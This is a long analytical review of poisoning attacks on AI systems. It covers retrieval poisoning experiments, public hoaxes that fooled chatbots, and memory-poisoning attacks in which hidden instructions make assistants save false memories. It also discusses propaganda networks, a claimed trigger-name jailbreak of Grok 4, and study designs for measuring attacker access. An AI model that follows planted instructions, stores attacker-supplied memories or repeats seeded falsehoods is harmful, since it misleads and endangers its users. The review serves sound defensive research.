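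Five planted passages among 2.7 million is a poison rate of about 0.0002%, but that rate is a poor measure of the attack's difficulty because the model reads only the five passages the system fetches. In the black-box test on Natural Questions, about 96% of the fetched passages were the attacker's. When the system fetched more than five, genuine passages came in and the success rate fell. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) concludes that PoisonedRAG works only if the fetched passages include more planted ones than ones with the correct answer.

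Zou and colleagues also tested their attack on a chatbot with 21 million Wikipedia passages and on an agent that can search several times before answering. Black-box success was 94% to 100% on the chatbot and 52% to 72% on the agent. In both tests, they put the attack passages into their own copy of the data. They justify assuming that an attacker would have such access by citing the 6.5% estimate for Wikipedia edits, which they too misread as a share of articles.

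*Confundo* (2026) argues that published success rates overstate the practical threat because real systems don't index documents word for word. For example, the operator's software may split a planted text so that the part matching the question ends up in a different passage from the false claim.

### Do stronger models resist?

*DenialRAG* (2026) ran five attacks on four cheaper models and four frontier models. All five succeeded less often on the frontier models, but the improvement was modest. With a single planted passage, the PoisonedRAG attack's success rate fell from 54.7% on the cheaper models to 42.8% on the frontier models. The rate for CorruptRAG-AK, an attack from *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* that uses one fluent, encyclopedia-like passage, fell from 76.5% to 64.7%. So an attacker doesn't always need to plant most of the passages the model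 retrieves.

Newer versions aren't consistently safer either. The new attack in *DenialRAG* succeeded 52.3% of the time on GPT-4o, 69.3% on GPT-5.2 and 39.7% on GPT-5.5. One possible reason is that a passage may present its content as newer information. A model can reject a claim that contradicts its training data, but it can't use that data to check whether the fact has changed since training.

*InceptionRAG* (2026) found the opposite trend with an attack that spreads false evidence over several texts. The attack succeeded 88.0% of the time on Gemini 2.0 Flash and 46.0% on the small Llama-2-7B, which often failed to connect the texts. Although these models differ in much more than size, it is plausible that a more capable model is better both at rejecting a simple false claim and at piecing together the scattered evidence this attack relies on.

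Comparisons between companies' models are less reliable. *Semantic Chameleon* (2026) found attack success rates ranging from 46.7% on GPT-5.3 to 93.3% on Llama 4, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 60.0%. But it tested only 15 cases per model, so GPT-5.3 and Claude differ by two cases. Their order reverses if one counts unsafe answers instead, since GPT-5.3 gave five and Claude gave one. *Architecture Matters* (2026) cites a larger benchmark, with 13 attacks and 7 defences, in which systems built on Claude were markedly more resistant.

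### Measuring a defence properly

Simple filters did little against PoisonedRAG. Removing duplicates had no effect, because GPT-4 wrote each poisoned passage separately. Rejecting text to which a language model assigns low probability also failed, because the poisoned passages were fluent and a filter strict enough to catch them would reject many genuine ones.

A defence that lowers the overall attack success rate may still make attacks succeed on new questions. In *Prevented is Not Protected*, Dahal and Xiong (2026) ran the same questions with and without poison, and with and without each defence. Some defences stopped attacks on certain questions but made the attacker's answer appear on others where it hadn't appeared before. The overall rate doesn't show this because the two kinds of change partly cancel out.

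They also separate answers that endorse the false claim from answers that merely mention it, and the ranking of defences can change with the criterion. Zou and colleagues' earlier study counted a success whenever the wrong answer appeared anywhere in the output, even if the model mentioned it only to reject it. When they checked GPT-4's answers by hand, the success rate on Natural Questions fell from 97% to 92%. This difference is small, but it could be larger for models that discuss their sources more critically.

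### An invented hot-dog champion and an invented card-game title

All of the above is simulated. Two live tests on commercial chatbots were much cruder and still worked.

In early 2026 the BBC technology reporter Thomas Germain spent 20 minutes writing an article for his own website that ranked technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs. He put himself first, citing a championship that doesn't exist. *Poisoning AI Training Data* (Schneier, 2026) quotes his account of the results. Within 24 hours, ChatGPT, Google's Gemini app and the AI Overviews at the top of Google's search results were repeating the ranking, but Anthropic's Claude was not. Some answers noted that the article might be a joke. After Germain edited it to say it wasn't, the chatbots seemed to take it more seriously for a while.

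Germain also made up a ranking of traffic police by hula hoop skill. The interviewer in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* searched for the ranking during the recording, and Google's AI Overview presented the invented officers as real. This search is a useful check because someone other than the page's author saw the effect.

Ron Stoner claimed to be world champion at 6 Nimmt!, a real card game with no world championship that Stoner knew of. Stoner spent about twenty minutes buying a $12 domain, putting a press release on it, and adding a paragraph that cited the press release to the game's Wikipedia article. Several leading models named Stoner when asked who the champion was. The text of the account doesn't name the models or mention any that gave a different answer, so it can't be used to compare products. The Wikipedia edit lasted from early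 2025 until minutes after Stoner published the story.

Stoner wrote both the Wikipedia article and the press release. A system that counts sources without checking where their information came from would treat the two as corroborating each other.

Neither author reports asking a fixed set of questions a fixed number of times, so the tests don't give a success rate. They do show that an attacker needs no special access, because anyone can publish a web page, and commercial systems found these pages and relied on them.

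### Why a question nobody else has written about is the easy case

Germain and Stoner both chose topics with almost no competition. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* notes that Google's search data for Germain's topic is a flat line. Stoner estimated that the internet had about ten meaningful sources on the championship question, and picked it partly because there was no known fact to contradict.

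For such a question, the planted page is likely to be among the few results the system fetches, even if the site is obscure. Nothing in the other results or in what the model learned during training contradicts the page's claim. Zou and colleagues created the same situation by filling all five places in the results with their own passages.

Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider then published a rival article that ranked herself first, but the chatbot still named Germain. In the Scientific American interview, he explained that by then his BBC report and several blog posts had repeated the original ranking. This is a guess about a single failed attempt, but if he is right, the number of pages mentioning him mattered more than their content, because he had said in the BBC report that the ranking was false.

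An anonymous commenter on Schneier's post pasted an answer from another chatbot, Grok, that correctly described the ranking as a deliberate fake. So press coverage can also correct a chatbot's answer, but only if someone finds the lie interesting enough to debunk.

Topics covered by many sources aren't necessarily safe. Germain mentions an unnamed study of questions about the best product of some kind. In about 44% of cases, ChatGPT cited a company's own blog post that ranked the company first. ChatGPT may cite a page without following its advice, but having many sources offers little protection if most of them are advertising.

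### This is not evidence about training data

Germain is very unlikely to have poisoned training data, despite what Schneier's title says. Within a day, the article would have had to enter the training data and the developer would have had to train and release a new model, whereas a search engine only had to index the page.

Stoner distinguishes between the two and describes the test as an attack on retrieval, but also predicts that the Wikipedia edit will end up in the weights of every frontier model trained after a scrape that includes it. Stoner didn't test this prediction, and a single paragraph could easily be left out of the training data or fail to change the model.

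Asking the same models with web search switched off would have been a simple first check. The results get harder to interpret over time, because later training data may include articles about the hoax. A model could then identify the "champion" without having learned from the fake page.

### False claims and hidden instructions

Germain and Stoner published false statements. In prompt injection, the attacker instead plants instructions for the model, such as to ignore the user's question, send a file somewhere or save a note. Both attacks require the model to fetch the attacker's text, and people often call both "poisoning", but they need different defences. A developer can try to stop a model from following any instruction it finds in a web page, but the model can't ignore every claim in the page, because the claims are the reason for fetching it.

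Zou and colleagues compared the two directly by replacing their false passages with instructions to give the wrong answer. The instructions succeeded in 62%, 93% and 71% of cases on the three collections, while the false passages succeeded in 97%, 99% and 91%. On the first and third collections, where the gaps were largest, the system also fetched fewer instruction texts than false passages, so the lower success rates don't show that the model was better at resisting instructions once it had read them.

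Instructions are more useful to an attacker who wants an agent to act, or to remember something.

### Does everyone share one memory?

MINJA, an attack by Dong and colleagues, needs only ordinary requests and can make an agent use the wrong patient's data whenever anyone asks about a certain patient. The attacker asks about that patient and adds a misleading reason to look up a different one. The agent follows this reasoning, and the system saves the exchange. The attacker then repeats the request with shorter and shorter explanations until the saved record looks like an ordinary question with a wrong solution. When another user later asks about the patient, the agent retrieves these records as examples to follow.

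The researchers made 10 or 15 such requests for each target and mixed them with 30 to 50 harmless ones from other users. On average, 98.2% of the attack requests produced the intended false reasoning, and so did 76.8% of later test questions. The rate for test questions ranged from 57.0% on one hospital database to 98.9% for a shopping agent.

Harmless records weakened the attack in some settings. On that hospital database, success fell from 68.9% with 25 harmless requests to 31.1% with 100, but it stayed above 80% on a second hospital database and in the shop. Sunil and colleagues found a much steeper fall, but their test used only two attack requests per attempt, and two of the legitimate records already in memory were about the same patient. Doubling the attack requests to four made no significant difference, but four is still far fewer than 15. The two studies are reasonably consistent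 if success depends on how many good and bad records about the same patient are available to be chosen as examples.

These attacks fail when each user has a private memory, because attackers could mislead only themselves. Dong and colleagues point out that an attacker could hijack the victim's account, but someone with that access has simpler ways to do harm.

Some systems share memory between users. In a hospital, staff benefit from each other's earlier queries, so the attacker would be a colleague or someone with a stolen login. *MemPoison* (2026) gives the example of workplace chat programs such as Slack and Discord, where an assistant summarises a group's conversation into one store. Any member can then influence the answers other members get. An outsider can too if the group lets anyone join, but at a typical company the attacker would need to be an insider or have a compromised account.

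### Reaching a private memory through a document

An outsider can also reach a private memory if the user asks the assistant to read something the outsider wrote. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) criticises one early attack of this kind because the agent had to store the same text hundreds of times, which simple deduplication would prevent.

Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, needed only one document. The attacker hides an instruction in a web page, email or shared file, and the assistant saves a false memory about the user, such as a preference for a certain brand. The researchers tested 700 combinations of document and false memory. These are the shares that the assistant saved when the model itself decided what to remember:

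| Model | Memories meant to change its answers | Memories meant to change its actions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 91.5% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 95.0% | 81.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 67.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 6.5% |

An automated search found the hidden instruction, so a casual attacker would probably succeed less often. A simpler method from earlier work succeeded less than 5% of the time on GPT-5.5 and never on Claude, though it succeeded 79.0% of the time on DeepSeek's model for the first kind of memory. Success rates were also usually lower when a separate program managed the memory.

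A saved memory does nothing until a later conversation brings it up. That happened 90% to 98% of the time when the conversation was about a related subject and 3% to 18% of the time otherwise. The abstract says that poisoned memories caused the intended actions in 60% to 89% of evaluations, but this counts only related conversations in which the assistant had already saved and retrieved the memory. For Claude, the 60% looks very different once the earlier steps are included:

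0.065 × 0.94 × 0.60 ≈ 3.7%

The researchers' own end-to-end figures for actions range from 3.0% to 66.0% across models in related conversations and are at most 5.0% in unrelated ones.

The researchers also tried some of the attacks by hand on the companies' own websites. ChatGPT and Claude each saved the false memory in 24 of 25 cases, and Kimi in 22 of 25. These results are good evidence that the problem exists in real products. They don't measure how often the attack succeeds in general, because the researchers chose attacks that had already worked in the laboratory and targeted their own accounts.

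### How long does a false memory matter?

In *MemoryDojo*, an agent reads one poisoned tool result and then continues with ordinary tasks. With GPT-5.6 Luna as the model, the attacker's aim appeared in 7.8% to 21.0% of later tasks, depending on which of five memory systems the agent used. Tuning the attack text to each system raised the range to 9.3% to 46.3%. Four of the systems almost always stored the poisoned text, so most of the difference in these rates came from what the systems fetched later and whether the model acted on it.

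The effect was far weaker when the memory already held about 50 harmless conversations. It then appeared in at most 5.3% of later tasks, the rate for Memora, and disappeared entirely in another system, Letta. Because an agent performs many tasks, the attacker still succeeded at least once in 45.2% of Memora's test runs. The per-task rate is the relevant one for a biased shopping tip, but the per-run rate matters for forwarding a confidential file, because a single success does the harm.

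### Companies are already trying this

Microsoft (2026) reports real attempts to write to the private memories of people's AI assistants for advertising. Its researchers reviewed links in email traffic over 60 days and found about 50 different prompts from 31 companies. The links were typically behind buttons that offered an AI summary of a web page. Clicking one opened the user's assistant with a prompt already filled in, telling it to summarize the page and remember the company as a trusted source.

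The attack requires one click from the user. The request then reaches the model as if the user had typed it, so a rule against obeying instructions in web pages wouldn't necessarily stop it. All the companies were legitimate businesses, and free tools for making the buttons are available.

Microsoft counted attempts but doesn't report how many people clicked, how many assistants saved the note or whether any recommendation changed. It says that effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases researchers could no longer reproduce previously reported behaviour.

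### Protecting memory

Pulipaka and colleagues used an automated optimiser to rewrite the assistant's standing instructions to resist false memories. With the new instructions, GPT-5.5 saved 1.2% of the false memories meant to change its answers, down from 99.8%, and Kimi saved 6.2%, down from 95.0%. When the attacker adapted to these instructions, the figures rose to 15.2% and 64.6%, while Claude and Gemini stayed at zero. The adaptive attacker could see the format of the defended prompt, which many real attackers couldn't.

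Screening requests before the agent handles them can miss attacks and block harmless requests. Dong and colleagues asked GPT-4o to flag malicious requests. A prompt written for the hospital attack caught 131 of 135 on one database but none of the 135 in the shop. A general prompt caught 53 in the shop, but on the hospital database it also flagged 34 of 50 harmless requests, which would make the agent nearly unusable.

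Dash and colleagues found that existing defences against prompt injection don't cover memory poisoning, and that agents which save and retrieve memories more readily are easier to exploit. Developers could make an agent save less, or ask the user before it saves anything, but this would make it less convenient to use. Giving each user a separate memory would block the attack by Dong and colleagues unless the attacker had access to the victim's account, but a hospital's agent would then lose the shared examples that made its memory useful.

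## What deliberate manipulation has been observed outside research

The companies that Microsoft found writing to assistants' memories wanted their products recommended. Other outsiders have tried to change what language models learn or read for propaganda, as a protest or as a joke. News reports about these attempts often run together four facts that need separate evidence:

1. somebody published the text
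2. an AI system took it in
3. an answer changed because of it
4. the change came from training, not from a search made while answering

### The Pravda network

Pravda (Russian for "truth") is a group of about 150 websites that spread pro-Russian material. According to The Decoder, they published some 3.6 million articles in 2024, or nearly 10,000 a day, aimed at 49 countries. The sites copy their stories from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers rather than producing their own, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). The American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation, warned in February 2025 that the network seemed to be aimed at chatbots more than at people.

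The network owns its sites, so no moderator can delete the articles. But publishing copied articles is a poor way to get text into training data, because developers remove duplicates and often drop pages in other languages. Developers can also block 150 known domains far more easily than comments scattered across other people's sites.

*A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025) reports an audit by NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation. NewsGuard tested ten leading chatbots on 15 false claims that the Pravda network had spread. The chatbots repeated the claims in 33.55% of answers, refuted them in 48.22% and gave no answer in 18.22% (Militarnyi, *Russia ‘Infected’ Chatbots with Propaganda*). Those percentages fit a total of 450 answers, which would be three questions per claim for each chatbot.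 Seven of the ten cited Pravda articles as sources.

These citations are good evidence for the second fact. They suggest that the chatbots used search, and Sadeghi and Blachez wrote that the network was infiltrating the "retrieved data" of chatbots. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) quotes that phrase, although its headline refers to training data.

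Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, got much lower figures. In April 2025 they put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok through the ordinary websites. They asked each chatbot every question four times in Manchester and four times in Bern, for 416 answers in total. Of these, 21 (5%) supported a false claim. Pravda links appeared in 34 answers (8%), all from Copilot or Grok, and four of those 34 used the link to support a false claim.

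The researchers blame data voids, which are subjects that reliable sources have barely covered. The hot-dog hoax worked for the same reason.

### Why one audit found 33% and the other 5%

Alyukov and colleagues used three kinds of question, and the share of answers with a Pravda link depended heavily on the kind.

| Questions | Example | Answers | With a Pravda link |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 from NewsGuard's audit | Did Zelensky ban Truth Social? | 160 | 14 (8.8%) |
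| 3 on widely debunked claims | Do NATO forces fight in Ukraine? | 96 | 0 |
| 5 on details found only in Pravda stories | Did a Russian missile kill NATO generals in Sumy? | 160 | 20 (12.5%) |

The 8% average depends on the mix of claims the researchers used. With ten widely debunked claims and three obscure ones, the same chatbots would have linked to Pravda in about 3% of answers.

The choice of subjects can't explain the whole gap in repeated claims, though. Even if all 21 false answers had been responses to NewsGuard's five questions, the rate for those questions would have been:

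21 ÷ 160 ≈ 13%

That is still far below NewsGuard's 33.55%. Those five claims may have been unusually easy to reject, but the gap could also come from something else, such as the wording of the questions. NewsGuard asked chatbots why Zelensky had banned Truth Social, Donald Trump's social network, although he had not banned it. Alyukov and colleagues asked whether he had and requested a yes or no. NewsGuard's question assumes the false claim is true, so the chatbot has to contradict the user to answer correctly.

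The date of the academics' test may also matter, because they ran it almost seven weeks after NewsGuard published. By then, journalists had written about some of these claims and partly filled the voids. In an informal retest that the University of Technology Sydney published in November 2025, ChatGPT and Copilot rejected two of the claims NewsGuard had tested and linked to fact-checkers.

The two teams also tested different chatbots and may have scored answers differently. Alyukov and colleagues say that NewsGuard published neither its full list of questions nor its scoring rules, so nobody can work out how much each difference contributed. They also say NewsGuard counted claims even when a chatbot had flagged them as disinformation. NewsGuard's results have a separate category for refuted claims, so it's unclear how much this affected the 33%.

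Neither figure estimates how often ordinary users see propaganda, because neither team sampled real users' questions. NewsGuard's figure is more relevant to someone who has already heard a false story and wants to know more. The academic figure is closer to what a neutral questioner would get, but only on subjects the network has written about.

### Does the lower figure rule out training?

Alyukov and colleagues argue that if the Pravda network had successfully groomed the models, links to its sites would appear in answers to all kinds of questions. This is a weak test of what the models learned in training, because a working link to a specific article normally comes from search, not from the weights.

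The false answers without links are more relevant. Gemini gave 14 of the 21 false answers and never linked to Pravda. Those answers could have come from training data, from pages Gemini read but didn't cite, or from error. The researchers doubt that the models were making things up, because several chatbots supported the same false claims. But chatbots will often agree when they guess at a yes-or-no question or have learned from the same text. Gemini's answers to the same question differed 17% of the time, which looks more like uncertainty than a firmly learned belief.

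Propagandists can also fill a data void deliberately. Lawfare describes how they spread a story across fringe outlets, which AI systems then repeat. Alyukov and colleagues accept that a campaign could do this but don't think Pravda does, because it copies pro-Kremlin stories whether or not Western media have covered the subject. They may be right about the network's intentions, but a chatbot that finds only a Pravda page still has only pro-Kremlin material to draw on.

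Pravda content can also reach training data indirectly, through Wikipedia. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* found that Wikipedia contributors steadily cited Pravda sites as sources. Blocking the network's 150 domains would not remove claims that editors had already copied into Wikipedia. The investigators suggest that this may affect models trained on Wikipedia, but their evidence is Pravda content in chatbots' answers, which the chatbots could have found through search.

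### Advertising on Reddit

In 2026 the clearest new attempts came from advertisers and pranksters. Moderators of a Reddit forum on biohacking told 404 Media that companies selling peptides and hormone treatments were secretly posting there so that chatbots would pick up the posts (*Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search*). The moderators can see the posts much better than they can see the effect on chatbots' answers. OECD's *AI-Driven Spam Campaigns Manipulate Reddit to Influence Chatbot Outputs* (2026) states that the campaign distorts those answers, but an AI wrote that summary.

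Thomas Germain of the BBC, who carried out the hot-dog hoax, provides better evidence that commercial falsehoods reach users. He told Scientific American that he had found AI answers about a medical product that drew on a fake study its maker had put online. The false information again reached the answers through search.

### The president and the rabies story

The Reddit group r/poisonai, which some reports call r/poison, started in January 2026 and had about 46,000 followers by August, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026). Its members post absurd claims in the hope that AI systems will absorb them. One claim was that Donald Trump had died of rabies on 7 June 2026 after Vice President JD Vance infected him.

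DuckDuckGo's Search Assist, which writes a summary above the search results, repeated the story on 25 June, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1644* (2026). The summary cited a false article on a site called WKNA49 and an ABC News story unrelated to Trump. One of the reports collected in the database entry says that WKNA49 had picked up the Reddit story and presented it as news. DuckDuckGo corrected the result and said that somebody had "deliberately tricked" the tool.

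This case establishes the first three facts about as well as an outsider could. It was almost certainly not a training attack, because the incident was recorded only 18 days after the invented death and the summary cited the page it had used. OECD's *DuckDuckGo AI Spreads False Trump Death Story After Reddit Data Poisoning* (2026), another AI-written explanation, attributes the incident to "poisoned training or input data" without saying which.

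A data void can exist even within a heavily covered subject. Few people get more press coverage than an American president, but newspapers don't publish daily articles confirming that he is alive, so a search about his death may find mostly pages that say he is dead.

Reddit told AdNews that it had taken no action against the group because the posts are clearly satire. It does remove spam, and says that recent improvements have caught around 25,000 fake posts and comments. The group's members can therefore keep posting. An AI developer can ignore their posts by excluding one forum, but that would not have kept out the copy on WKNA49.

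### Feeding bad pages to crawlers

Other activists target training directly. According to TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini*, they want to give future systems so much misleading material that the systems become less useful. Some website owners use tools such as Nepenthes and Poison Fountain for this. The best evidence that such text reaches real datasets is the single Nepenthes page that Zhang and colleagues found in FineWeb.

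That establishes the first two facts for one page. It doesn't show that the page affected any model trained on FineWeb, and a single page of nonsense is very unlikely to do so. Poison Fountain's fluent mistakes seem more likely to affect a model, but the activists would probably need thousands of pages to match even the modest effect that Alber and colleagues got from false medical articles.

Wilkowski, a Polish writer on digital humanities, doubts that poisoning works as a protest. In *AI poisoning* (Wilkowski, 2026), he argues that an attack would have to make AI useless for at least some important tasks, but most attacks affect one user or one system until the company fixes it. He also discusses Glaze and Nightshade, which alter artists' pictures to hinder image models. Critics found that people could get round this protection fairly easily, for example by resizing the picture. Those tools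 protect images, so their weaknesses are little evidence of how well false text works.

Activists, unlike secret attackers, also need publicity to recruit people, and that publicity shows developers which sources to exclude.

### Did a name unlock Grok 4?

A more specific claim is that Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, learned from jailbreaks during training. Jailbreaks are texts designed to make a model ignore its safety rules, and people had posted many of them online. According to the claim, mentioning one particular name was enough to make Grok 4 drop its restrictions as a result. If this is true, people with no special access planted a backdoor in a major commercial model.

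The claim is plausible because public posts end up in training data, and a name that keeps appearing next to jailbreaks could become associated with them. Researchers have also planted triggers in experiments using only a few hundred documents. But the main evidence is the model's behaviour, which has at least two other explanations.

Text posted online can change a model's behavior when the model finds it through search. When Grok 3 came out, it apparently looked up relevant posts on X, Musk's social network, for every reply. *Grok 3 is highly vulnerable to indirect prompt injection* (Willison, 2025) reports that a user posted instructions along with a made-up word, and that Grok then followed them whenever somebody used the word. To the person typing, this looks exactly like a trained backdoor. xAI admitted that Grok 4, when asked for its surname, searched the internet and picked up a viral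 meme (Willison, 2025). The company's fix included telling Grok not to trust outside sources about its own identity.

The other explanation is that Grok 4 had few restrictions for the name to remove. The LessWrong post *xAI's Grok 4 has no meaningful safety guardrails* reports that the model complied with plainly worded dangerous requests just after its release. A harmful answer to a prompt containing the name is therefore weak evidence that the name caused it, unless the model refuses the same request without the name or with a different one.

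In a similar case in early 2025, the jailbreaker known as Pliny the Liberator got Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-Max to produce obscene lyrics, using text planted online months earlier. Some observers mistook this for training-data poisoning, according to The Stack's *AI agent whisperer liberates LLM to spout filthy Cardy B lyrics*. But Pliny had said that the attack used the model's search tool, and a security researcher classed it as prompt injection. In *Poison in the Pipeline*, Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator (2025) make a stronger claim of training-data poisoning about DeepSeek's R1 model, which they say was not using the internet. However, they infer the role of training from the model's behaviour and don't show the training data.

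Outsiders can't easily tell whether a model's behavior came from its training data. When Grok produced antisemitic posts in 2025, some people suspected that its training data had become more hateful. In Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'*, a researcher said this was hard to judge without knowing what the data contained. Even if the jailbreak texts did reach Grok 4 through training, the people who wrote them may only have been sharing them with other users. In that case, the texts would have affected the model without being a deliberate attack on its training data.

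### What the lack of confirmed training attacks means

The cases differ in how far the evidence goes:

| Case | Published? | Taken in? | Answer changed? | Through training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pravda network | Yes | Yes, by search | Yes, in some answers | Not shown |
| Companies posting on Reddit | Yes, according to moderators | Claimed | Claimed | Not shown |
| r/poisonai and DuckDuckGo | Yes | Yes, by search | Yes | Almost certainly not |
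| Nepenthes | Yes | Yes, one page in FineWeb | Not shown | Not shown |
| Grok 4 and the name | Yes | Probably, by search or training | Claimed | Not shown |

In an older confirmed case, users taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to produce racist messages in 2016, but Tay kept learning from its users after release. For current models, writers still rely largely on experiments. *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning* (Anand, 2026), published on 4 December, bases the warning in its subtitle on the 250-document study by Souly and colleagues. Vectra AI, a security company, found no figure for how often such attacks happen in any source it checked for *Data poisoning*. It still calls the threat "no longer theoretical", citing malware in a popular model repository and a laboratory study of medical text, neither of which is an outsider's attack on a real model's training data.

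One possible reason for the lack of cases is that few people design attacks for training. Many people do seem to try to influence AI in general, given the millions of Pravda articles and the thousands of people in r/poisonai. But an advertiser who can change a search-based answer this week has little reason to wait months for a new model. Crawlers collect pages regardless of why they were published, so text written for search could also become training data.

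A second possibility is that attempts fail. This is likely for crude campaigns, since Graf and colleagues found in simulations that few planted comments would reach the final data and that later training removed most of their effect. A false claim about a famous person also has to compete with a huge number of honest pages. These arguments are weaker for a backdoor with a rare trigger, because hardly any other pages contain the trigger and a few hundred documents may be enough to plant the backdoor.

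Attacks might also succeed without anyone noticing. Techdirt's *Automated ‘Pravda’ Propaganda Network Retooled To Embed Pro-Russian Narratives Surreptitiously* argues that, because AI companies reveal little about their data, outsiders can look for manipulation only in chatbots' answers. Checking answers can reveal a general shift in the views they express but will usually miss a backdoor. Searches of the data can miss attacks too. Carlini and colleagues looked for malicious purchases of expired domains and found none, but they could have missed a small one.

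How much the silence should reassure anyone therefore depends on the chance that a successful attack would come to light. Suppose, purely for illustration, that someone starts out thinking there is a 20% chance that an attack has succeeded. If successful attacks have a 90% chance of becoming known, and none has, the estimate should fall to:

(0.2 × 0.1) ÷ (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8) ≈ 2%

If they have only a 5% chance of becoming known, it should barely move:

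(0.2 × 0.95) ÷ (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8) ≈ 19%

If a popular chatbot had learned to praise one company or repeat one government's claims to everybody, millions of people could notice. A hidden backdoor would be harder to notice. Activists would probably publicize one they had planted, but a thief or an intelligence service would have good reason to keep quiet.

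## How to test an access assumption on real systems

Waiting for an incident is a poor way to learn whether outsiders can reach a model's training data, because a successful attack may never be discovered. Researchers can test for such access without poisoning anything. He and colleagues ask for this kind of work when they call for "more evidence on how data manipulation can be achieved".

Four study designs cover different parts of the six questions about writing, collection, curation, quantity, persistence and ordinary use.

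| Design | Questions it can answer | Whose permission it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Passive measurement of real infrastructure | Can an outsider write to the source? Does anyone collect it? | Usually nobody's, for public pages and records |
| Sandboxed copies of sites and filters | Does the text survive curation? With added training runs, also how much is enough and whether the effect lasts | Nobody's, within the software and data licences |
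| Harmless markers on the researcher's own pages | Does anyone collect the page, and does it survive curation? | Nobody's for the researcher's own pages, the owner's for any other |
| Audit by the developer | All six | The developer's, and for some tests that of users and contractors |

### Measuring without changing anything

In a passive study, researchers look at public records, archived pages or incoming traffic. Carlini and colleagues studied expired domains and Wikipedia's edit log this way, and Graf and colleagues studied comment sections.

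Such a study can underestimate or overestimate exposure. Carlini and colleagues left out attackers who break into a website or tamper with unencrypted downloads, so the true exposure may be higher than they measured. Graf and colleagues may have overestimated exposure, because some sites block automated posts. They also used Common Crawl as a proxy for the crawlers of large AI companies, which may visit other sites or return more often. A passive study also can't measure how planted text would affect a model.

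Looking up public records requires nobody's consent, but researchers may find a weakness that hasn't been fixed. Carlini and colleagues told the maintainers of all ten datasets about the weaknesses in them, and also notified Wikipedia. Researchers who log visitors to a domain also collect IP addresses, which European law can treat as personal data, so they need a plan for storing and deleting them.

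### Copying the site and the filters

Researchers can safely test how software and published filters treat planted text in a sandbox, like the private copies of WordPress that Graf and colleagues used. These tests can't show what a real site owner would delete or what a company's private filters would remove.

The language tested also matters. Graf and colleagues expect poison to be a bigger threat in languages with less text online, because the same number of planted pages makes up a larger share of that text. A low result for English is therefore only weak evidence that a Basque model would be safe.

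Researchers can check a sandbox by running ordinary pages through it and comparing the pages that remain with a finished public dataset. *Anti-AI in the Wild* did this for the nonsense pages in FineWeb, but with only one surviving page to compare. A thousand ordinary pages would make a much better test.

This design doesn't require anyone's consent, so the main ethical decision is what to publish. Developers can use survival rates to fix their filters, but a finished tool for mass posting would mostly help spammers.

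### Planting a marker and looking for it later

A marker is a harmless piece of text that appears nowhere else, such as a description of an invented object with an invented name. The researcher puts markers on pages they own, waits for crawlers to collect them, and then looks for them in datasets and models. This is a mild live test, since it changes what a real system takes in.

The researcher can also find where a marker was lost. The website's log shows whether a crawler fetched the page. OpenAI publishes the IP addresses of its crawler, GPTBot, so the researcher can tell its real visits from fake ones. Common Crawl's archive shows whether that crawl captured the page, and a finished open dataset shows whether the text survived curation.

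The result also depends on when the marker goes online. GPTBot's collection period for GPT-6 Astra ended in about May 2026, while Anthropic gives July 2026 as the end date for Claude Opus 5. A marker that went online in June would have been too late for GPT-6 Astra but possibly in time for Claude Opus 5.

Suppose 4% of placements survive extraction and filtering, which is about the rate that Graf and colleagues found for planted comments. With 100 independent placements:

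expected inclusions = 100 × 0.04 = 4

chance of no inclusions = 0.96¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.017, or about 2%

A test with 100 placements would probably be enough to show that the route exists, but it would give only a rough estimate of how often placements reach the dataset. If the researcher finds four markers, the 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from about 1.1% to 9.9%. An attacker who wanted 250 documents in the dataset might then need between about 2,500 and 23,000 placements.

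Now suppose the researcher makes 300 independent placements and finds none:

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049

If the true rate were 1% or higher, a study of this size would have less than a 5% chance of finding no inclusions. The researcher can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. At a rate just under 1%, someone with 25,000 pages would still get nearly 250 of them included. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 placements with no inclusions.

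### Why 300 pages on one site are not 300 tests

Pages on the same site tend to succeed or fail together. The crawler may never visit the site, or a blocklist may remove the whole domain. If the pages share a layout, the text extractor will probably treat the marker the same way on all of them, and deduplication may remove pages that look too similar.

In the extreme case, a site's pages all get in or all stay out. If each site has a 4% chance, 100 markers on one site still give four expected inclusions on average, but the chance of finding none is 96% instead of 2%. Three hundred markers spread over ten such sites amount to ten tests:

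0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.049

Finding none would then rule out only rates above about 26%.

Researchers can fix this by using many unrelated sites and counting sites as well as pages. Ron Stoner paid $12 for a domain in the card-game hoax, and at that price 300 domains would cost $3,600. But new domains that nobody links to are not much like the established blogs where an attacker would leave comments. It would be more realistic to put one marker on each of many existing sites, with the owners' permission, since posting without it is spam even if the text is harmless.

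The marker should also resemble the attack text the researcher wants to assess. A random string may fail a quality filter that a fluent false claim would pass, and rewriting would probably remove the string. But the marker shouldn't contain false claims about a real person or product, because search tools may show it to users long before anyone trains a model on it.

Telling developers in advance could spoil the test, since they might exclude the pages. The researcher could instead leave a dated list of markers with a third party and give it to the developers afterwards, so they can find the markers in their data and delete them.

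### Searching an open dataset

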